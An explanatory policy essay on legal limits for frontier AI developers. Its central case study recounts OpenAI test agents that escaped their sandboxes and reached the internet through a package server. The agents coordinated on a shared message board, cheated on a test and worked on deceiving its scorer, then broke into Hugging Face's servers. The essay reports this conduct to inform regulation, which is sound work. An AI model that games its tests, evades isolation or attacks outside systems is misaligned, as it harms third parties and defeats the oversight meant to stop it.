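# Whether controlling AI requires limits on the companies that build it, and how legislators without technical expertise can write them

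## The question and the kinds of limit a law can set

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. There are only a handful of them, because the work takes so much computing power, energy, capital and specialist skill (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples; Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large general-purpose models. Few laws restrict what these companies may do while building their models. Whether there should be more such laws, and whether legislators without technical training can write them, is now a matter of political debate. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI had developed "too fast", according to an Associated Press story carried that December by WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station.

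### Two meanings of control

People mean different things by "controlling AI". Engineers usually mean that a developer can make a model do what the developer intends, and can notice and intervene when it does something else. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defines the loss of this control as a system failing to follow the objectives humans intended, or humans being unable to oversee it and intervene effectively. Under this definition, a model that behaves well is already out of control if nobody could stop it. Legislators use "loss of control" more loosely. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the phrase appears in California's law, a United States Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice, but policymakers share no working understanding of what it means.

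Control over the developer is the public's power, exercised through a legislature, an agency or a court, to find out what a company is doing and make it change course. This is distinct from control over the model, because a company could fully control a dangerous model and answer to nobody for how it uses it, or obey every statute and still lose control of its model.

Separating the two meanings leaves two questions. Does controlling an AI system require controlling its developer, or would companies left to themselves keep their systems under control? If the public does need control over developers, can legislators who are not engineers write laws that provide it?

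Companies have their own reasons to be careful. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) give the example of a food processor, which will not stay in business for long if its products make people ill. But they say any regulation starts from the premise that private and public interests overlap only partly. Schuett and colleagues assume that market pressure will lead frontier developers to spend too little on safety, especially where outsiders would bear much of the harm. The companies' record can support or weaken this assumption.

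Both questions raise the worry that the people who understand AI systems best work for the companies the law would bind. Developers learn about their models before any regulator does, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds that some of this knowledge is tacit, so even a legal duty to share information might not convey it. Coglianese and Lazer describe the same problem in older industries, where firms can usually work out how to reach a public goal more cheaply than government can, but lack the motive to spend money on it or reveal what they know. Relying on the companies for advice is also risky for a legislature. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that a regulator with too little expertise is less able to enforce rules and more open to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. The gap in expertise may also be growing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation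 Research Institute told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee, although her institute campaigns for compulsory audits and so has an interest in making that case.

### From training to release

A law can apply to any of the four stages a model passes through. In training, the developer runs a very large computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In internal testing, staff and sometimes outside specialists measure what the model can do. In internal use, employees use the model within the company, for instance to write software or help build the next model. At release, customers or the public get access. The stages overlap, since staff may already rely on a model that is still being tested, and some models never reach the public.

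Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, announced the model on 7 April, and then gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The time between first internal use and release has probably shortened since GPT-4, but companies often do not publish it.

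This period matters for the law because a model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change company code or start training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this, because no customers can complain and no independent researchers can test the model. Yet product law traditionally begins to apply when a product enters the market. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial plans to the regulator before and during testing.

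In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Newer laws mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper still found gaps in all four American and European frameworks they examined.

### Seven kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by whether they govern how a firm plans, how it acts, or what outcome it must achieve. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this scheme to AI and adds disclosure and liability. The other kinds of rule are outright prohibitions and licences. The knowledge a legislator needs to write a rule, and an official or court needs to apply it, depends on the kind of rule.

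| Kind of rule | Everyday example | What the legislator must know | What the enforcer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No knives in an aircraft cabin | Which object or act is too dangerous to allow, and how to define it | How to recognise it |
| Prescribed method | Every new car must have seat belts | Which method works, for all firms and for years ahead | Whether the firm used the method |
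| Required result (performance standard) | A ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, by whatever means the employer chooses | How much harm to tolerate, and how to count it | How to measure the result |
| Required process (management-based rule) | A meat processor must have a plan for finding and controlling contamination | The aim, and what a serious plan contains | Whether the plan is sound and the firm follows it |
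| Disclosure | Nutrition labels on food | Which facts matter, and to whom | Whether the published facts are true |
| Licensing | A surgeon needs a licence to operate | What makes an applicant competent | Whether this applicant is competent, before work begins |
| Liability after harm | A person who wrongfully injures another with a knife pays damages | Who should pay, and for what degree of fault | What happened, and who caused it |

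The airport rule works because everyone involved can recognize a knife, but nobody has such a simple test for a dangerous model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one bill in Congress to ban "superintelligence" defines it by a list of abilities, including the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. An inspector could establish that only by testing a model that had already been built.

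Rules that prescribe methods are easy for inspectors to check but very hard for legislators to write. Coglianese and Crum consider them infeasible for general-purpose AI. Developers are often surprised by what their models can do, so a regulator could hardly foresee every use and dictate a safe design for it. Prescribed methods also go out of date. Schuett and colleagues' example of a specific rule is a requirement to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. In the same chapter, they cite research suggesting that a newer technique, which works on a model's internal representation of harmful behaviour, may be better at making it refuse harmful requests. A statute that required the older method could have kept developers using it even if the newer one proved better.

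A law can require a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it, but only if somebody can measure the result. Instruments can measure chemical exposure, but Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that testing AI models for dangerous abilities was still far from a rigorous science. A standard written for one use of a model may also miss the dangers of another. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and later lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies. A standard for accurate orders would not cover the new danger.

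Coglianese and Lazer turned these difficulties into a test for choosing among rules. Government can require results where it can measure them cheaply, and it can prescribe a method where firms resemble one another and their technology is stable. The case for a required process is strongest where neither condition holds, because the firm's own knowledge is most valuable there. Prescribed methods are a poor fit for frontier developers because their technology is far from stable, even though the developers are few and arguably quite alike.

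The weakness of required processes is that a firm can write a plan and then ignore it, so much depends on how the law is drafted. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act made heavy users of toxic chemicals draw up plans to use less, but did not require them to carry out the plans and kept the plans from the public. The 1992 federal rules on chemical accidents went further and required a compliance audit every three years. Coglianese and Crum think required processes are arguably the only kind of rule equipped for general-purpose AI, and they too propose routine audits, with emergency audits in extreme cases. Auditing of this kind is demanding because the auditor must be able to judge whether a well-written plan is also a good one.

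Disclosure requires less agreement about what is safe, as Toner and Fist pointed out in 2023 after a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation. A developer can report its test results, security practices and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) before anyone has settled what a good result looks like. They thought licences to train frontier models would be much harder to introduce at that time, because agencies lacked capacity and the field lacked mature practices for judging applicants. The workshops included technical contributors from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Toner then sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which shows how hard it was to assemble expertise without the companies. Coglianese and Crum note, however, that firms can game the tests they report, and that ordinary readers struggle with the technical documents developers publish.

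Under a liability law, legislators do not have to predict whether a fault will lie in a model's data, design or training. However, the court must trace a harm back through the developer, any firm that adapted the model and the person who used it, and Coglianese and Crum expect claimants to find this difficult. Compensation also comes only after the damage and is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, although the prospect of paying it may make a company more careful.

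Whatever kind of limit legislators choose, they must also decide how precise to make it. Schuett and colleagues contrast a principle, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with a rule that names the exact test a developer must run. Precise rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend beginning with principles under close supervision and adding rules as knowledge improves. Their case depends heavily on the claim that judging a company's safety practices is significantly easier than specifying them. If they are right, a legislature of laypeople can set a general duty and delegate the judging to an agency, an expert group or a private body. Whoever does the judging would still need expertise, which is why the same chapter urges governments to build it up quickly. Nuclear regulation in the United States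 followed the opposite order, beginning with concrete rules that in-house experts wrote and moving towards principles later.

### Five questions for any law

Laws on frontier AI differ so much in form that a comparison needs some fixed points. Five questions provide them.

1. Whom does the law bind? It may cover everyone who uses AI for a certain purpose, anyone who trains a certain type of model, or only companies above a certain size.
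2. What is the trigger? This is the measurable fact, such as revenue, spending or training compute, that brings a company or model under the law. Toner and Fist favour compute as part of a definition because it is fairly easy to measure, but they warn of evasion. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones.
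3. What must the company do, and at which stage? A duty that begins at release leaves internal use untouched.
4. Who supplies the expertise? The company may assess itself, or the law may bring in an agency, independent scientists or paid auditors. If the company pays the auditors, their independence needs protection.
5. Who can order a stop? A duty to publish a policy or report an accident does not in itself give any official the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

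### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states have acted in its absence (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, the biggest developers must make their safety frameworks public and tell state officials about critical safety incidents. The frameworks are the developers' own written policies on which dangers they test for and how they will respond, and Delaney and colleagues observe that neither act sets a minimum standard for their content. Illinois will soon require independent audits. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Several bills are before the US Congress, where Democrats will take over both chambers in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026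 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that both the state laws and the federal proposals presuppose a coherent regulatory regime under a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, and that the United States does not have one.

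## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that let it work through a long task by itself. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and their attempts to cheat led to the attack, which nobody at OpenAI had told them to carry out.

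Most of the public evidence comes from two reports of August 2026, a technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the second. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over six days, according to the report's opening, reproduced by beSpacific (2026). They took no payment, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not whether the company's safeguards worked or whether it investigated itself well. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

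### Warnings from May to early July

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in "sandboxes", computing environments closed off from the internet, and switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out the most a model could do. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server, and they escaped through that server.

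The first signs came during training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent was given a spreadsheet task with links it could not open, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, which turned the server into an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through it. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this at about the same time, but the activity continued through June.

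On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The response changed only after the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable late on 4 July. When staff investigated on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew of. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

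### The break-in and its discovery

By 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a weakness that the repairs had not covered. The same day, an agent set up a new message board. Greenblatt reports that this agent had concluded its task had no legitimate solution. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours, and within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They also wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had plainly cheated, so they began working on ways to deceive the scorer.

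Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main reason seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, which was the most common purpose METR and Redwood found in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, and OpenAI says agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host them. The investigators rarely saw agents trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

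The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, together with weaknesses in the company's own software. By OpenAI's count they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and they gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers. The harm to customers appears to have been small, as Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents' access would have let them do much more, but they stopped there because of what they were looking for.

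Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that it had detected an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI system. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its internal systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, two of which it had already replaced while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, and OpenAI told the public the next day, 21 July.

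The shutdown took longer than the attack. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and others derived from it, and on 29 July it found one more version still available and shut it down.

### What OpenAI decided

Several of the causes were choices that only OpenAI could make, including the design of the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computation per task than its customers can buy, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox. The company had partly trained this behaviour into the model.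 When it reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the model had earned rewards for getting around obstacles by improper means and did so more often as training went on.

The isolation depended too much on one server. Many separate runs shared a credential for it, so agents that were supposed to work alone could find one another. OpenAI has since put two independent layers of network control around its riskiest work.

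OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on models that help its staff write code and much less on research runs. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not check it. If it is roughly right, a safeguard within OpenAI's reach could have prevented the attack.

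There is less evidence on staffing. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from state attorneys general, quotes a news report in which four unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices describe many tests running at once and employees struggling to keep up with the data. OpenAI's own account supports a narrower concern about who decides whether a test continues. On 27 June the staff on call effectively made that decision, and the company plans to settle who may pause or end such work. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

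OpenAI also decided whom to tell. On 6 July it told the maker of the package-server software about the weakness it had found, which is normal practice in computer security. As far as its report shows, it had no legal duty to tell any public authority that agents under test had seized part of its infrastructure. It restarted the tests a day later, though no outsider had looked at the repairs.

A law on released products would not have covered any of this attack. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its employees used. METR and Redwood estimate that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI was already selling that model, but the version under test had reduced safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, its product settings reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by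 a factor of more than 100. The released version could therefore have met a strict safety standard while the test version of the same model was breaking into Hugging Face. A law on how customers use AI would not have applied either, because no customer was involved.

Requiring developers to test their models before release could make such incidents more frequent if the law doesn't regulate how they test. ExploitGym was itself a safety measure, since its results help OpenAI decide what safeguards a model needs. A legislature that requires tests for dangerous capabilities therefore has a reason to regulate the test conditions too.

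### Other incidents, and the cost of late notice

Agents that leave their sandboxes to cheat on a task seem to be a problem across the industry, so punishing OpenAI alone may not be enough. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These cases vary in gravity, and few are on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

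OpenAI has made the same point in its own defence. A spokesman said California's lawsuit over the break-in "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has identified, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it is a poor argument against a general law, since such laws are usually written to address problems that every developer shares.

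The Australian case shows why it matters how soon a developer tells the people affected. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, including a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, as IBTimes UK reported in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The government learned of the 18 June access on 10 September, 12 weeks later. Hugging Face had been able to replace its stolen credentials within days because it had detected the break-in itself. An organisation that has noticed nothing cannot fix the vulnerability, look for further damage or warn anyone until the developer tells it.

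Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such cases there are. According to the state's complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public by mid-November. If these figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the cases. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

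### Whether existing law is enough

The argument for new limits starts with the harm to Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test, gained nothing from it and could not have known it was taking place. Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to work least well in this situation. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers or products, although the agents did considerable damage to its research systems.

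Hugging Face, however, might have kept the agents out with tighter security, since they relied on two flaws in its software and on passwords its users had published by mistake. But the agents were also finding weaknesses that nobody had known about, and it is a lot to expect every website to be secure against hundreds of cooperating agents. It would have taken far less effort to stop the test on 27 June, which only OpenAI could do.

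Computer-crime law fits this case badly, although opponents of new limits can point out that breaking into computers is already illegal. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI maintains that it did not intend the break-in. Civil liability fits better, because a court can order a careless company to pay for damage it did not intend. But Hugging Face's losses seem to have been limited, and damages for them would not reflect how much worse the break-in could have been.

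Public authorities instead used consumer-protection law and their investigative powers. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They argued in their letter that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on similar grounds (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry on 10 September and sent 16 questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). At the end of September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

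California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, did not cover the incident, and the suit relies on two much older and more general grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. To decide that claim, a court may have to weigh the danger of OpenAI's tests against their value to society. A legislature writing a law on testing would make roughly the same judgement, but the court would make it for one company and after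 the event.

The subpoena also shows that a general power to ask questions may yield little. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed findings. By December 2026 the case was only weeks old and no court had ruled on these claims.

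If California wins, the fines may matter little. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents and fined both of the OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. It could also count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. An order to change its practices would be the first outside limit on OpenAI's testing to result from the break-in, and it would come at least four months afterward.

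The companies acted much sooner. Besides the shutdowns in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A regulator would probably have struggled to move as fast. The companies lost time against their competitors by pausing, and the pauses are evidence that developers sometimes restrain themselves.

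But the pauses came after the damage, and OpenAI alone decided when each would end. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, another agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours before staff intervened. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that it expected staff to pause within 30 minutes if they could not rule out a serious problem. After the September incident, it said it would again pause training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards. No authority was responsible for checking whether the August measures worked before OpenAI relied on them.

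A law aimed at this weakness could require a developer to stop a test when agents get out, to notify the owners of any system the agents enter within a fixed time of the entry, and to have an outsider examine the repairs before restarting. It would not have to tell engineers how to build a sandbox. Legislators could write the notification rule with little technical help, since American states already require companies to report thefts of personal data. The rule on stopping a test is harder to write because there are dozens of incidents a year, many of them trivial, and somebody has to decide which ones count as an escape. On 27 June the staff on call saw an alarm, a message board and a misused server, and they judged that the test could go on.

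## The companies' own safety promises

The leading developers have written policies in advance for decisions larger than whether to stop a test, such as whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. No law required these frameworks at the time, but California, New York and the European Union have since required the largest developers to have them. If companies reliably kept such promises, the case for further legal limits would be weaker.

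### From threshold to safeguard

A framework consists mainly of conditional promises. The company picks a dangerous ability that its models do not yet have and commits to certain protections if a model acquires it. The company decides this before it has a finished product it wants to sell.

For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with catastrophic effect.

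Anthropic starts with quick tests of biological knowledge to find out whether a model has reached this threshold. These tests once helped it argue that the risk was low, but its models now pass most of them. A high score does not prove that a novice could build a weapon, so the company also supported a large "wet-lab" trial, which involves practical laboratory work. In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) called the results ambiguous and said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

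The promised response is a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Separate programs called classifiers screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it has tightened security against theft of the model's weights. It switched these protections on in May 2025 as a precaution, without having settled whether a model had crossed the threshold.

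This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary framework can work. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, at what it calls a reasonable cost. But the company set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is compulsory only if the assessment covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version of the assessment leaves out important information. In February 2026 Anthropic said none of its models required such a review yet.

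### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the October 2024 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company called this "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

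Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The industry-wide recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists differ most clearly on models that could help a team of experts create a new weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the industry should probably protect such models well enough to stop even well-funded thieves. Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to share policy recommendations with governments.

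Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are careful, it will delay as long as it needs to be as careful as they are. Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and the rival's safety is in doubt. A pause in that situation would set Anthropic back the most and, by the company's reasoning, do the least good.

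That reasoning concerns competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It also says in its announcement that ambiguous test results make it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, that US policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the protections it once planned may be beyond any single company. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

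The last of these reasons is partly persuasive, since a private company can hardly be expected to keep out a determined intelligence service. It justifies giving up a particular safeguard, but not the promise to pause when that safeguard is missing, because any company can stop work on its own. The case for dropping the pause therefore depends almost entirely on what competitors would do. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it became hard to keep, so nobody found out whether the company would have honored it.

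Anthropic did make the change openly. It also promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with safety goals that it will grade itself against. Outsiders may learn more about the company under the new policy, but they have fewer firm commitments to hold it to.

The retreat from the pledge to pause was the largest of several. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently would lead to further testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed them. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, and some are plausible. For instance,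 it argued that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a public model into helping than to steal a model. It also added new thresholds during this period.

Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July 2026. Its board must approve each change, and no outsider can block one. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

### Whether all three leading developers have retreated

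In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accuses all three leading companies of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, within two years. ARI wants Congress to make standards compulsory, and it followed in August with a blueprint for a binding federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

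Anthropic's documents support the accusation against Anthropic. The evidence against OpenAI and Google is much weaker, because ARI does not identify any commitment that either company abandoned. Later in the article, ARI repeats that developers have "backslid on safety commitments" and adds that they have allegedly reinterpreted requirements they set themselves, again without an example.

OpenAI's conduct in September lends some support to ARI's claim. California alleges that a training run continued for two hours after an agent escaped. If this is true, OpenAI broke the 30-minute rule for pausing that it had announced weeks before. But no court has tested the allegation, and breaking a rule is different from weakening a written framework. ARI offers no evidence against Google. Its claim about all three developers may be right, but the clear evidence concerns only Anthropic.

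### Competition as a game between two companies

Anthropic's argument about its rivals has a standard form in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 8. Each can be careful, which takes longer, or rush. If they make the same choice, they get 4 each. If only one rushes, it gets 7 and the other gets 1. Rushing also raises the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, so each company that rushes costs both companies 2.

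| What the companies do | Payoffs to A and B without a rule | Payoffs to A and B with a fine of 2 for rushing |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| A rushes, B is careful | 5 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| A is careful, B rushes | −1 and 5 | −1 and 3 |
| Both rush | 0 and 0 | −2 and −2 |

Both companies would rather be careful together than rush together. But without a rule, A does better by rushing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if B rushes. B is in the same position, so both rush and end up with 0 each. A promise to be careful does not change these payoffs, so A still gains 1 by breaking it.

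A fine of 2 for rushing reverses the result. If B is careful, A now gets 4 for being careful and 3 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets −1 for being careful and −2 for rushing. A does better by being careful in both cases, and the same is true for B, so each company earns 4 instead of 0. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for a law that restricts it.

The fine works only if the company expects it to cost more than the 1 it gains by rushing. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to be more than 4. A regulator with few experts will catch fewer violations, so it needs heavier penalties or better access to what goes on inside the company.

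The game leaves out several things that could make a law unnecessary. Companies compete over many models, so B can respond to a rushed release by rushing its own next one. If B then rushed every time, A would gain 1 once and lose 4 in every later round. The threat of such losses could lead the companies to restrain themselves for years, but each would need to see what the other was doing, and outsiders see very little of internal testing. Each would also have to expect the competition to continue. A company that believed the first developer to automate AI research would win outright might not expect any later rounds.

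Reputation and liability can have the same effect as a fine. If A expected to lose more than 1 because customers would leave or courts would make it pay for accidents, it would be careful without any new law. The July break-in suggests that neither is strong yet, since OpenAI reported no effect on its customers and Hugging Face's provable losses seem small. A judgment against OpenAI in California could change this.

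Foreign competitors are the most serious difficulty for a national law. Suppose B is a foreign company outside the law's reach and rushes regardless. A law that forces A to be careful lowers A's payoff from 0 to −1 and raises B's from 0 to 5. An accident is less likely because only one company is rushing, but B takes most of the market. The example assumes that the two companies are level, and a rival well behind would gain less. A's disadvantage also depends on how much the law delays it. A duty to stop a test when agents escape would hardly decide a race between countries, but a ban on training larger models might.

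The payoffs also leave out everyone except the two companies. Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in, and an accident with a more capable model could hurt many more people. So even if the two companies kept every promise to each other, they might settle on a level of care that suited them but was too low for the public.

### Evidence of restraint

Companies have sometimes been more careful than this model predicts. Besides the pauses that followed the July incident, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests Astra did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. No official had ordered OpenAI to shelve it, and competitors were still releasing models.

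OpenAI's decision to shelve the release is evidence of self-restraint, but it has other possible explanations. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the launch might have gone badly. A Senate inquiry and several state investigations were also under way, which gave OpenAI more reason to avoid another incident. Shelving a public release also does not by itself stop employees from using or testing the model, and the July attack began in testing.

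Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

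Embedded evaluators would address a weakness that the game exposes, because companies may be more willing to hold back if someone they trust can confirm that their rivals are doing the same. How much the evaluators could achieve depends on their terms of access. METR and Redwood's access to OpenAI in August did not cover the company's safeguards, and a company that invites evaluators in can usually limit what they examine or end the arrangement.

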